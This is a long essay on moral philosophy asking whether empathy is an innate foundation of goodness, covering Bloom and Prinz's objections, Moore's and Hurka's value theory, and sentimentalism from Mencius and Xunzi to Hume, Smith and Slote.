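# Empathy as an innate foundation for moral goodness, and the objection that it leads to bad outcomes

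## What it means to say that goodness rests on empathy

Empathy is feeling, or vividly imagining, what you take another person to be feeling. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith made it central to their accounts of morality, calling it "sympathy", and many writers since have held that human goodness grows from a natural disposition to feel with and for other people. Critics answer that people can be moral without empathy, and that acting on it often makes things worse. The best-known recent critics are the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom. Much of the disagreement depends on the words "empathy", "innate" and "foundation", which different authors use differently.

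### Five reactions to a crying stranger

Suppose a man walking through a railway station passes a woman who is crying on a bench because somebody has stolen her bag. He might have several reactions.

Psychologists use the term emotional contagion for catching another person's emotion without necessarily knowing where it came from. Someone's mood might drop without their noticing why, and panic spreads through a crowd in the same way. The philosopher Karsten Stueber points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* that people experience a caught emotion mainly as their own.

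Or he might feel sad and know that the sadness he feels is hers. That is empathy, and it requires him to distinguish himself from her. Some philosophers add that both people must feel something about the same thing. On this stricter view, a mother whose son is happy about a football result must be glad about the result itself, not simply glad that he is happy, to empathise with him.

He might also work out that she is upset, and roughly why, but feel nothing. This is cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person feels without feeling it. The thief may have it too, and may use it to choose the next victim. In the Social Science Bites interview *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (2026), Bloom called cognitive empathy morally neutral because a kind person needs it to choose a good present and a bully needs it to find words that hurt.

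Then there is concern, which means caring, for her own sake, that she fares well. Many authors call it compassion. The man can have it without sharing her feeling. The American social psychologist Daniel Batson notes in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that people feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feeling to share. In a 2014 essay quoted in The Dish's *We Shouldn’t Feel Each Other’s Pain?* (2014), Bloom gives the example of a friend whose child has drowned. You can love the friend and want to help without feeling the same anguish.

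Finally, her crying might upset him so that he wants relief for himself, which is called personal distress. It can lead him to help if helping is the quickest way to stop the crying, but walking to the far end of the platform would relieve him just as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* gives one reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan in which the two travellers crossed the road because they felt the wounded man's suffering and could not bear it.

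These reactions often come mixed. At the funeral of a friend's child, you may catch the mood of the other mourners, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and also resent losing the afternoon. Researchers have trouble separating these reactions too. Bloom complains that popular questionnaires ask how much you care about others, how well you read them and whether you tear up when they cry, and then combine the answers.

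In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) distinguishes empathy from concern with the example of a drug addict who takes another hit and is euphoric. If you share her feeling, you feel joy, but if you care how her life goes, you worry. The psychologist Martin Hoffman instead counts a feeling as empathy when it fits the other person's situation better than your own. He would therefore call it empathy if you felt sad watching a child play happily because you knew, and she did not, that she was seriously ill. Prinz, who defines empathy as feeling an emotion that we take the other person to have, would have to call it concern.

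### Who uses which word

Hume and Smith wrote about "sympathy". The word "empathy" dates from 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener coined it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Hume first used "sympathy" for the way one person's feelings pass to another. In his account, our idea of someone's passion becomes so lively in the imagination that it turns into the passion itself. He also used the word for contagion, for the power of suggestion and, later, for something close to benevolence. Smith's "sympathy" relies more on imagination, in that you put yourself in the other person's situation and consider how you would feel there.

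Batson's vocabulary causes the most confusion, because both sides cite his experiments. *These Things Called Empathy*, his chapter from 2009, lists eight states that researchers had called empathy, from copying someone's posture to feeling distress at their pain. His experiments concern "empathic concern", a feeling *for* someone in need, which he distinguishes from feeling *as* the other feels. He has said that he knows of no evidence that the other states produce unselfish motivation, except where they lead to concern. So a reader who takes his results as a defence of shared feeling against Bloom has probably misread both men. Bloom attacks "emotional empathy", meaning feeling what others feel, and recommends compassion. Prinz uses "empathy" and "concern" in much the same way, and he too prefers concern, though he doubts that moral judgement rests on either.

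The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu disagree with Bloom and Prinz about what empathy is. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2017), they observe that when somebody else hits their thumb with a hammer, you imagine feeling a pain like theirs but don't feel pain in your own thumb. On their account, empathy is this act of imagination, so it is strictly a mistake to talk of "feeling empathy". Unlike Smith's exercise, theirs requires you to imagine being the other person, not yourself in the other's place. Treating empathy as imagination matters in practice because people can imagine things on purpose but can't easily decide to feel something.

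The dispute over terminology reflects a factual disagreement about whether concern can arise without any shared feeling. The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks of emotional resonance as the core and concern as a layer around it. Batson doubts that concern requires this resonance, at least in humans. Persson and Savulescu suspect that empathy drives concern, and they worry that people who got rid of empathy would lose concern too. If they and de Waal are right, Bloom's proposal to give up empathy and keep compassion would not work.

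### What "innate" means

A trait is innate if it develops without being learned from experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, Paul Griffiths traces the word to the ancient idea that some of an organism's characteristics come from its own nature while others reflect its surroundings. Philosophers of biology still disagree about how to make this precise, and some would drop the word. In *Conceived This Way*, Northcott and Piccinini defend the concept, arguing that a trait is innate to the extent that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it.

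Nobody learns to grow wisdom teeth, yet no baby has them and a dentist can remove them. An innate disposition to empathise could likewise appear late, and upbringing could strengthen or weaken it. Bloom thinks that the foundations of empathy are built in and that a great deal of development follows, but he still rejects empathy as a moral guide. His disagreement with its defenders is therefore not about whether empathy is partly innate.

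Equating "innate" with "genetic" or "heritable" can also lead people to misread the evidence. Genes contribute to every human trait, including the ability to speak French, which people plainly learn. The Brains Blog's *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* makes the general point that being genetically caused is neither necessary nor sufficient for being innate. Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a population is due to genetic differences. Having ten fingers is innate, but its heritability is low because most of the variation in how many fingers adults have comes from accidents. Twin studies estimate heritability, so they can help explain why one person is more empathic than another, but they bear only indirectly on why people have empathy at all.

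A trait can be innate without being good. Evolutionary psychologists describe favouring one's own group as a universal human trait, but few people would conclude that we ought to do it. Griffiths argued in a talk, summarised on the blog Evolving Thoughts in *griffiths on human nature report*, that people who call a trait innate switch without noticing between three ideas: that it is hard to change, that most members of the species have it, and that it has a purpose. It is easy to go from thinking that a trait has a purpose to thinking that it is as it should be, but the second claim needs its own argument.

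### Six things "foundation" can mean

Hume is unclear about how moral approval depends on sympathy. Prinz therefore separates six possible relations, and the claim that goodness rests on empathy means something different under each. The theft at the station can illustrate all six.

Empathy might be a component of moral judgement. When the passer-by judges that the thief did wrong, part of his judgement would be the woman's misery, which he feels second-hand and directs at the thief. Without that shared misery, he would not be making a moral judgement. Philosophers test this claim by comparing what people feel when they condemn an act with what its victim feels, and psychologists have surveyed which emotions go with which offences.

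Empathy might instead cause the judgement. Suppose the woman is only frightened, and the passer-by's condemnation consists of anger. Feeling some of her fear could still have made him angry. The causal claim depends on whether he would have condemned the theft if he had not first felt some of her fear. Experiments that raise or lower empathy bear on this, and so do cases in which people condemn an act that has no victim to feel with.

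A third possibility is that people need empathy to develop a moral sense, even if they can later make moral judgments without it. An adult can read about a stolen bag in the newspaper, feel nothing and still think the theft wrong. Perhaps he can do so only because, as a small boy, he pushed another child over, felt some of that child's hurt and so understood what was bad about pushing. The relevant evidence comes from people who seem to have lacked some form of empathy since childhood, which is why psychopathy and autism come up so often in this literature.

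Empathy might also be a guide to moral truth. The passer-by jokes about people who don't watch their luggage, sees the woman's face fall, feels the sting himself and realises that he has been unkind. Prinz agrees that this happens but doubts that empathy is a reliable guide. Checking its reliability requires an independent standard, such as a rule of fairness or the number of people an action helps. Some studies allow such a check by setting empathy against fairness, one victim against many, or the in-group against outsiders. How much they show about empathy's reliability depends on whether the reader accepts the standard.

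The claim may also be that empathy justifies moral judgements. If someone asks the passer-by why the theft was wrong, he may say, "Imagine how she feels." He could mean that the shared feeling makes his verdict correct, or he could be pointing to the real reason, the harm to her, which would be just as much a reason if nobody imagined it. Prinz takes the second view. Experiments can show how often people appeal to empathy when they defend a judgement, but whether the appeal justifies anything is a philosophical question.

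Finally, empathy might be what motivates people to help. On this view, ten people on the platform may all agree that somebody ought to help the woman, but the one who gets up is the one who feels her misery. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which helping requires a sacrifice, and from studies of donors and professional caregivers.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Those who call empathy a foundation also disagree about how much of morality rests on it. The philosopher Michael Slote treats it as the sole foundation of moral judgement. Hoffman calls it the "bedrock of morality" but thinks moral agents also need principles of care and justice, which come from elsewhere. Writers also differ in whether they are discussing judgement or action. Hume's claim and most of Prinz's reply to it concern judgement, whereas Bloom is mostly concerned with what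 people do, including whom they help, what policies they support and when they go to war.

### Two objections

The objection that morality does not need empathy has to be assessed separately for each of the six senses. One clear case of a person who never shares anyone's feelings but learns right from wrong would show that moral development does not strictly require empathy. It would not refute the weaker claim that empathy usually helps.

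The objection that empathy makes things worse needs a different kind of evidence. Bloom (2017), in *Empathy and Its Discontents*, argues that empathy is narrow, biased and insensitive to numbers, and that it can lead to cruelty and exhaustion. A few bad episodes would not show that empathy is harmful in general, since any motive sometimes leads to harm. The objection requires comparing what people do out of empathy with what they would do out of another motive, such as compassion, anger at injustice or commitment to a rule. Studies of fairness, donations and group conflict show where empathy goes wrong, and research on carers and on training bears on whether the alternatives do better.

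The two objections are independent and can even conflict. Prinz argues both that empathy is a weak motive, which fails when helping requires sacrifice, and that it leads people to favour the wrong recipients. Persson and Savulescu find these claims hard to reconcile, because empathy cannot lead people astray unless it motivates them. Prinz could answer that a weak motive is strong enough to misdirect choices that require little sacrifice from the person choosing, such as moving a sympathetic patient up a waiting list when somebody else will bear the burden.

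## Instrumental and intrinsic goods, and which kind empathy is

When pity moves one patient up a waiting list, someone else waits longer. How much this counts against empathy depends on why we think empathy is good. If it is good only because it gets people helped, it has failed in this case to do what makes it good. If it is also good in itself, we have to weigh the harm against that intrinsic value.

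### Where the questions stop

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of someone who is asked why it is good to help people in need. They may answer that it is good for people's needs to be met. If asked what is good about that, they might mention the pleasure it brings, and if asked again, they will probably say that pleasure just is good. In this chain, helping people and meeting their needs are instrumental goods, meaning that they are good as means to something else. Pleasure is an intrinsic good, meaning that it is good for its own sake. Someone with other views might end the chain at friendship or knowledge.

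Some things are good both in themselves and for their results. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon says that we want harmless pleasures for themselves, medical treatment only for its results, and health and eyesight for both reasons. He asks where justice belongs. Socrates puts it with health, and Glaucon replies that most people would put it with medical treatment. We can ask the same question about empathy. Sitting with a grieving friend and feeling some of the grief is unpleasant. If empathy is like medical treatment, we should be glad to swap it for a painless substitute that comforted the friend just as well. If it is like health, the swap would lose something good in itself.

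Aristotle ranked happiness as the highest good because we choose it only for itself. We choose flutes and wealth for the sake of other things, and we choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and because we think they will make us happy. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) points out that this ranking looks absurd on a simple reading, because it seems to make a thing better for being useless. She suggests that honour, pleasure and virtue are conditional ends, which we want for their own sake given that we live human lives. People play games because they enjoy them, but games are worth choosing because people who work need to relax, and a whole life of games would be silly. More generally, a conditional good is good only when some further condition holds.

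Some philosophers deny that the chain of instrumental goods ends in an intrinsic good. The American pragmatist John Dewey thought that the solution to one problem becomes the source of the next, and that an end in one setting is a means in another, so a timeless list of intrinsic goods is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley argued that nothing has intrinsic value, and that even if something did, we could not know it, so it could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that not knowing whether a thing has intrinsic value does not show that it has none. That is true, but it doesn't help much in settling an argument about empathy. Dewey's view fits empathy quite well, since people who have received comfort may become readier to give it. If he is right, we can only ask what empathy does in a particular setting, and evidence of harm could decide the whole question.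 Anyone who defends empathy as good in itself needs some way of telling which things are good in themselves.

### Moore's isolation test

In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a thought experiment for judging whether something is intrinsically good. We imagine that the thing exists entirely alone, without its causes or effects, and ask whether it is good that it exists. To compare two things, we imagine each of them alone and ask which is better.

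Moore had used a version of this in *Hedonism*, an earlier chapter of the same book. He imagined one world full of mountains, sunsets and stars, and another that was a single heap of filth, and stipulated that nobody could ever see either. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and concluded that beauty has some value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that by 1912 he had implicitly dropped this conclusion. Even the test's inventor did not get stable answers from it, so its results are best read as considered opinions.

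Moore's test of asking what a thing would be worth if it existed alone guards against two mistakes. People tend to assume that whatever they cannot do without must be good in itself, but Moore thought that freedom might be necessary for anything very good to exist and still be worth nothing alone. People also assume that if one part of a good whole is worthless by itself, the other parts must supply all the value. Moore rejected this in favor of what he called the principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He doubted that the emotion aroused by Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth much in someone who was aware of no notes, and he thought that someone who heard the notes without the emotion would also be missing something. Yet he considered the two together one of the best things there is.

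Compassion has the same structure, since it combines an awareness of someone's pain with a feeling against that pain. The feeling alone has little value, because nobody would admire it if it were directed at the wrong object. Moore imagines, for example, a man who is full of pity for someone else's well-founded happiness.

Compassion could exist alone in a universe, because it doesn't require anyone to actually suffer. A spectator at *King Lear* feels real compassion for a man who never existed, and Moore thought that such states of mind could be great goods.

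### Good for its own sake, because of something else

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers often confuse two distinctions. The first, between final and instrumental goods, is about whether a thing is good for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The second, for which she reserves the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", is about whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from outside. If you merge the two, you have to say that anything whose value depends on something outside it is a mere means. Her counterexample is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people want partly for its own sake, but only because they can also cook with it.

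Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake because of that use, although an identical pen without that history would not be. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the examples of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and a wilderness that no human has touched.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen deal with two replies. The first is that the dress is really a means, because owning it makes people feel connected to Diana. They answer that we would still value the wilderness if nobody could ever visit it. The second is that the value belongs to the fact that Diana's dress exists, not to the dress itself. Since Diana is part of that fact, the fact's value doesn't come from anything outside it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the explanation runs the other way, so that if it is good that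 the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is good.

They also criticise Korsgaard for confusing the source of a thing's value with the features for which we value it. Conventions outside the chessboard set the rules of chess, but whether a particular move is legal under those rules depends only on the move and the position on the board. Similarly, our caring about something could be the source of its value even if we cared about it only for its own inner features.

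This matters for empathy because compassion always concerns something outside the person who feels it. Suppose two men each weep for a friend who says their child has died. One friend is telling the truth, and the other invented the death to get money. The two men feel the same. If you think the first man's compassion is more valuable, you think part of its value comes from its connection to a real loss, as the dress gets its value from its connection to Diana. Moore agreed that compassion for real suffering is better, as a whole, than compassion for imaginary suffering. But he thought a thing's intrinsic value could depend only on the thing itself, so he credited the extra value to a larger whole that includes the suffering.

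In *Value Theory*, Thomas Hurka shows that the total value is the same whether you assign the extra value to compassion or to the whole that includes it. He therefore calls a thing intrinsically good if it is good for its own sake, whatever its goodness depends on, which is also the traditional usage. Korsgaard's stricter sense of "intrinsic" changes little in the dispute over empathy.

### Which kind of good empathy could be

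Empathy might be valuable only as a means to people's welfare. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic evil, have to think so, because sharing someone's suffering is usually unpleasant. Hurka objects that if a torture victim's pain is the same in each case, hedonism implies the outcome is best if the torturer enjoys it, worse if he is indifferent, and worst if it pains him. Most people would reverse this ranking. You can avoid the objection by adding other intrinsic goods, such as knowledge, and still think of empathy as only a means to them, but then you have to explain why the torturer's enjoyment is so bad.

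W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) counts virtue among the intrinsic goods, along with pleasure, knowledge and justice. Hurka develops an idea that Ross and Moore shared to explain which attitudes are virtuous. His account begins with basic goods and evils, such as pleasure and pain. It is also good to love a good for itself or hate an evil for itself, and it is evil to love an evil or hate a good. "Hating" here covers being pained by something, wanting it to stop and trying to stop it. Compassion is therefore good because it is a way of hating someone's pain.

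The words "for itself" exclude personal distress. A passer-by who wants the crying woman at the station to stop only because she is spoiling his morning does not hate her misery for itself.

These principles support concern better than they support empathy. If you share the woman's distress at losing her bag, you hate something bad. But if you share a bully's glee, you take pleasure in someone's pain, which is evil by the same principles. Sharing a colleague's misery over somebody else's promotion means hating something good. So if empathy is feeling what another person feels, it is intrinsically good only when the feeling is appropriate to its object. Concern does not have this problem, because wanting someone to fare well is wanting something good.

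That brings the intrinsic view close to a conditional one. Kant thought that helping from sympathy alone has no moral worth, and that only a good will is good without qualification. Someone influenced by him could say that empathy is good in a person of good will and worthless, or even dangerous, in anyone else. Others would make sound judgement the condition, since a kind person with poor judgement can do a lot of damage.

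### Two worlds with the same pain

Suppose a climber is dying in great pain in a crevasse, and a man on a distant ridge can see her through a telescope. He can't reach her or call anyone, and she never learns that he is there. An avalanche kills him that night, before anything he felt could change how he treats other people. In one version of the case he feels deep compassion for her, and in the other he watches with indifference. Everything else is the same.

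If compassion is only a means, the compassionate world is no better, because the compassion achieves nothing. Many people will still prefer it, which suggests that they value compassion apart from its results. I am cautious about that inference, because compassionate people tend to help in ordinary life, and it is hard to ignore that association when asked to.

Numbers make the comparison easier, although nobody has a real scale for this. Hurka tries out the idea that an attitude's value can be up to half the size of its object's, so if the climber's pain counts as −10, the man's compassion could be worth up to +5. His own distress also counts, because Hurka thinks compassionate pain is good as compassion and bad as pain, which is why we sometimes keep bad news from our friends.

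| | Her pain | His compassion | His distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent onlooker | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Compassionate, no distress | −10 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Compassionate, mild distress | −10 | +5 | −2 | −7 |
| Compassionate, severe distress | −10 | +5 | −6 | −11 |
| No accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compassion makes the situation better, but never as good as if the climber had not fallen. This follows from Hurka's rule that compassion is worth less than the pain is bad. If the man's compassion were worth +12, the total would be +2, and it would be better for her to fall so that he could feel for her. With the numbers in the table, once the man's distress passes 5, his compassion leaves the world worse than indifference would, which gives some support to people who recommend concern without shared anguish.

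But if three compassionate onlookers are on the ridge, their compassion adds up to +15, which outweighs the pain. Hurka's rule, as he states it there, does not exclude this result, because each person's compassion is still worth less than the pain. Avoiding it would require an extra assumption, which may be reasonable, that each further onlooker's compassion adds less and the total always stays below 10.

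Moore reached a similar ordering in a different way. He classed compassion as a mixed good, one that is good as a whole although it essentially involves something evil. He used value "as a whole" for the value that comes purely from combining the parts, and value "on the whole" for the total once the parts' own values are added. In the climber's case, suppose that +4 of the man's +5 is for an attitude he could equally have towards a climber in a film, and that the remaining +1 arises because this climber's pain is real and the man knows it. The combination is then worth +1 as a whole, and adding the −10 and the +4 makes the situation −5 on the whole. With the film, the total is +4.

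Moore thought that an ideal world would include compassion for imaginary suffering but no real suffering. He rejected the religious argument that the world needs suffering so that people can respond well to it. But he held that where suffering already exists and nobody can prevent it, it is better for someone to pity it, and that we should take this into account when deciding what to do.

Others rate virtue much higher. Hurka cites Ross for the claim that virtue is infinitely more valuable than pleasure, and objects that a virtuous person's life would then be overwhelmingly good even in constant agony. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the Aristotelian position that virtue's value differs in kind from the goodness of states of affairs. If that is right, the values of compassion and pain should not be added together, and the table is misconceived.

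### What bad outcomes prove

Suppose a doctor meets a boy and his parents, feels for the boy and moves him up a waiting list. This spares the boy 10 units of pain, but a sicker girl whom the doctor has never met waits longer and suffers 30 more units as a result.

If empathy is only a means, this counts directly against it, with a score of −20. One case is weak evidence, but if doctors who simply followed the list did better over many cases, we would lose nothing by giving up empathy.

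If the doctor's compassion is good in itself, it is still worth +5 after the harm. The total is −15, so her decision was bad even though her feeling was good. Bad outcomes can therefore outweigh an intrinsic good without showing that it lacks intrinsic value. This defence of empathy is weaker than it looks, because the doctor could have felt the same compassion and left the list alone, keeping the +5 and avoiding the −20. The value of her compassion is a reason to feel it, but not a reason to order the waiting list by it.

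Evidence that empathy is partial can also count against the intrinsic view, because partiality can be a fault in the attitude itself, even where nobody comes to harm. The doctor felt a great deal for the boy and nothing for the girl, who was worse off. Hurka points out that if pain is equally bad whoever feels it, caring much more about one person's pain than about another's equal pain is disproportionate and a failing in virtue. He discusses a father who cares more about his own child than about a child in a distant country. Many people think the father should, and a theory can allow for this by holding that his own child's pain is a greater evil from his point of view. But the doctor is not the boy's mother, and having met him seems a weak justification for similar partiality.

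On the conditional view, the harm shows that the doctor's empathy lacked the condition it needs to be good, in this case sound judgement. But if every bad outcome proves that judgement was missing, no outcome could count against empathy. The defender therefore has to state the condition in advance, for instance that the doctor compares the boy with everyone else on the list before she acts. Two findings could then count against empathy. Doctors who feel for their patients and make the comparison might still favour the ones they have met. Or doctors who make the comparison but feel very little might do just as well, in which case the good results came from the comparison.

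## Theories that ground moral judgement in sympathy, from Mencius to Slote

Some of the doctor's colleagues will say that she was wrong to move the boy up the waiting list. Sentimentalists hold that such judgements rest on feelings and not on reason alone. Several go further and trace moral judgement to the single capacity to be moved by how other people feel. If these sentimentalists are right, the colleagues are using sympathy to condemn a doctor whom sympathy led astray, and we need an explanation of how this can happen.

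### Mencius and Xunzi

The Chinese philosopher Mencius, or Mengzi, who lived from about 380 to 300 BCE, imagines someone suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. Anyone would feel "alarm and compassion", in the translation given by 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi’s Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018). Mencius rules out the selfish motives of winning over the child's parents, impressing the neighbours and avoiding the sound of the child's cries. The last motive would be personal distress, so he was already distinguishing that from compassion. Because the sight is sudden, the onlooker also has no time to work out what he stands to gain.

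Mencius says what an onlooker would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well, but he doesn't say that the onlooker would run to help. The onlooker also doesn't have to share the child's feelings, since a toddler crawling towards a well is probably happy, so the reaction is closer to concern than to empathy. Nor is it yet a moral judgement, because nobody in the story has done anything wrong.

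Mencius calls this compassion the "sprout" of benevolence. He lists three more sprouts: a sense of shame, which grows into righteousness; a readiness to defer to others, which grows into propriety; and a sense of approval and disapproval, which grows into wisdom. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 9 of This Is the Way* quotes a translation in which people who fill out their sprouts can care for everyone "within the Four Seas", and people who fail to do so cannot even serve their own parents. Because sprouts can die, the existence of cruel people doesn't refute Mencius. But this also makes his claim hard to test, since he can always say that a cruel man let his sprouts wither.

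Another passage, *Mencius* 1A7, shows how Mencius thought a sprout should grow. King Xuan of Qi saw a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood could consecrate a bell. The king could not bear the animal's frightened look and told the man to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was saving money, but Mencius assures him that he was not being mean and had simply seen the ox and not the sheep. Mencius then argues that a king whose kindness reaches an ox could also be kind to his people. If he says he can't, he is like a man who lifts a great weight and claims he can't lift a feather. Mencius tells him to extend the heart he showed the ox to his subjects, just as people should extend the honour they show their own family's elders to other people's elders.

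The king's preference for the ox is the fault that Bloom and Prinz find in empathy. Mencius noticed it more than two thousand years before them, but he treats it as a starting point. He doesn't make clear how the king should extend his concern from the ox to his subjects. The king might picture a hungry farmer until he cannot bear that either, in which case compassion itself would spread. Or he might see that a farmer's hunger matters at least as much as an ox's fear, and act on that thought whatever he feels. Mencius tells him to weigh and measure his own heart, which sounds more like thinking than feeling. The advice doesn't seem to have worked on this king. According to Eno's *Mencius* (2016), Mencius took a post at the court of Qi in about 314 BCE and resigned in despair after Qi went to war to conquer the neighbouring state of Yan.

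A generation or so later Xunzi, in *The Nature of Man is Evil*, argued that people become good only through effort. He compared human nature to crooked wood, which needs a press frame to straighten it, unlike wood that is straight by nature (quoted in Buckingham, *Xunzi on Crafting Ourselves*).

Mencius and Xunzi disagree partly about the meaning of *xing*, "nature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Xunzi, he used the word for the inborn characteristics that all members of a species share. A manuscript from a tomb of about 300 BCE defines it in much the same way, which suggests that Mencius's usage was the unusual one. Xunzi called whatever people acquire through conscious action "artifice". He could therefore admit that everybody flinches when a child nears a well, but he would deny that flinching, left to itself, turns into virtue. Mencius had taken people's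 ability to learn as a sign that their nature is good. In a passage from Philosophy Break's *Mengzi Xunzi on Human Nature*, Xunzi replies that this confuses people's nature with their deliberate efforts.

Mencius compares our moral tendencies to sprouts, which grow towards their adult form in decent soil. In his view, a teacher has to find these tendencies in the pupil and cultivate them. Xunzi compares human nature to crooked wood, which doesn't straighten by itself, so a teacher has to shape the pupil to a standard that comes from the rituals and rules earlier sages worked out.

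Neither of them derives the judgement that an act is wrong from compassion. Mencius treats approving and disapproving as a separate sprout from compassion. Hume tried to derive approval from sympathy.

### Hume: from a wince to a verdict

In Hume's account of sympathy in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), when you see a friend wince, you think of pain because winces and pains have gone together in your experience. Hume thinks that this thought can turn into a pain because the two differ only in how forceful and lively they are. The extra liveliness comes from your awareness of yourself, which is always vivid and spreads to whatever you connect with yourself. You therefore sympathize more with a friend who resembles you, is near you or belongs to your family than with a stranger. Sympathy can also start from the cause of a feeling instead of its outward signs. Hume says that if he were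 present at a serious operation, the sight of the surgeon's assistants setting out the instruments and heating the irons would fill him with pity and terror before it began.

The French philosopher Sophie de Grouchy drew a political conclusion from memory's role in sympathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), she wrote in 1798 that privileged people who skip the "school of pain and adversity" will lack compassion.

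Hume explains moral approval through sympathy. If a woman in your street is generous, her generosity pleases the people around her, and by sympathy you feel some of their pleasure. Thinking of her generosity then pleases you in a special way, which makes you love her. Your approval is that pleasure, or that love. Hume explains our approval of justice similarly. A single just act can be painful to watch, as when a court makes a poor man pay a rich one, but we approve because the practice as a whole benefits society and we sympathise with the people who benefit.

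Hume saw a problem with this. If sympathy gets its force from nearness and similarity, it must weaken with distance, yet we give the same qualities the same approval "in China as in England". In his example, we may love a loyal servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, but we don't conclude that the servant has the better character. Luck raises a related problem. A generous man in prison has no chance to please anybody, but we don't think him any worse than a generous man at liberty.

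Hume argues that we correct our sympathy by taking up a "general" or "common" point of view. We set aside our own interests and our distance from the person, consider how that kind of character usually affects the people around it, and sympathise with those people. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, stresses that we do this to avoid constantly contradicting one another, and ourselves whenever our circumstances change. Somebody who calls a man "vicious" expects listeners to agree, and they would have no reason to if the word described only how the man affected the speaker. Hume compares this to eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but we don't say it has become less beautiful.

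The distant face still gives us less pleasure after we correct our opinion of it. Hume admits that our feelings don't always follow the general point of view either, so we may still love the servant more while rating Brutus higher. Our approval of Brutus therefore can't be the feeling we actually have for him. It looks more like a belief about what we would feel if we knew him, and we need some reasoning to reach that belief. Hume might not have minded, since he thought we often need a good deal of reasoning to arrive at a moral sentiment. But the need for reasoning weakens the claim that we judge through sympathy itself.

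Prinz calls the general point of view bad psychology, because people rarely adopt it and empathy is probably the main obstacle. That seems too strong, since Hume's theory only requires people to correct their verdicts, and they do this all the time. Hardly anybody thinks that murdering a stranger is less wrong than murdering their own brother, however differently the two deaths would affect them.

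A more serious limit is that Hume's general point of view directs our sympathy to the circle around one person. That suits judgements about character, which were his subject, but it is less help in deciding whether to send money to one family or to a village, because it does not require us to add up everyone the choice affects.

### Smith's spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), thought that approval comes from comparing two feelings. Suppose a man is screaming at a waiter because his soup is lukewarm. You imagine getting lukewarm soup yourself and find you would be only slightly annoyed. His rage doesn't match your imagined annoyance, so you disapprove. If he were weeping at his daughter's funeral, you would find that you would weep too in his place. Noticing the match is pleasant, and for Smith that pleasure is your approval. Approving of a man's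 grief can therefore be pleasant, although the grief we share with him is painful.

To decide whether somebody deserves punishment, we put ourselves in the place of both the victim and the offender. We ask whether we share the victim's resentment and whether we can go along with the offender's motives. The victim need not actually feel resentment. When a man has been murdered, for example, we feel it for him because he can't.

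Smith's counterpart to the general point of view is an imaginary onlooker, the impartial spectator. We begin by caring what the people around us think of us. But we discover that they often have a stake in the matter or don't know our motives, and that we are biased in our own favour. So we learn to imagine an onlooker who knows our motives and has nothing to gain, and we try to moderate our passions until he could share them. The man with the soup would be ashamed of himself if he did this.

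Smith did not think sympathy with victims was strong enough to govern us on its own. He imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed all of China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger would horrify him. Smith says that reason and conscience would stop him from making that trade, not the "feeble spark of benevolence". So a founder of sentimentalism already thought that fellow-feeling for distant people was nearly useless as a restraint, which is much of what Bloom argues now.

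Michael Slote objects to Smith that we can admire a sacrifice we would not have made. Suppose a stranger gives away a kidney, and you know that you would have kept yours. You approve of him even though your feelings don't match his. *On Moral Sentimentalism* (Roughley and Schramme, 2015) summarises an essay in which Karina Derpmann replies on Smith's behalf that the test is whether an impartial spectator would go along with the donor. Her reply seems right, but it makes Smith's theory depend even more on the spectator.

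### Slote: approval as warmth

Slote's own theory, which he set out in *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), does without the spectator. When a nurse sits up all night with a frightened patient, Hume's observer sympathises with the patient's relief, whereas Slote's observer empathises with the nurse's own empathy and so catches her warmth towards the patient. This second-hand warmth is approval. If the nurse is callous, the observer feels a chill, which is disapproval. Slote counts it as an advantage that only agents can be warm or cold, since on Hume's theory it is hard to see why we don't morally approve of a comfortable sofa, which also reliably pleases people.

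Slote's evidence is that moral judgements and empathy seem to vary together. We feel more for a child drowning in front of us than for a distant child we could save by donating to Oxfam, and we think it worse to ignore the drowning child. We flinch more from causing harm than from allowing it, and we judge causing it more harshly. We don't empathise with ourselves as we do with others, and we don't think it morally wrong to injure ourselves through carelessness. He infers that empathy must be part of our moral concepts.

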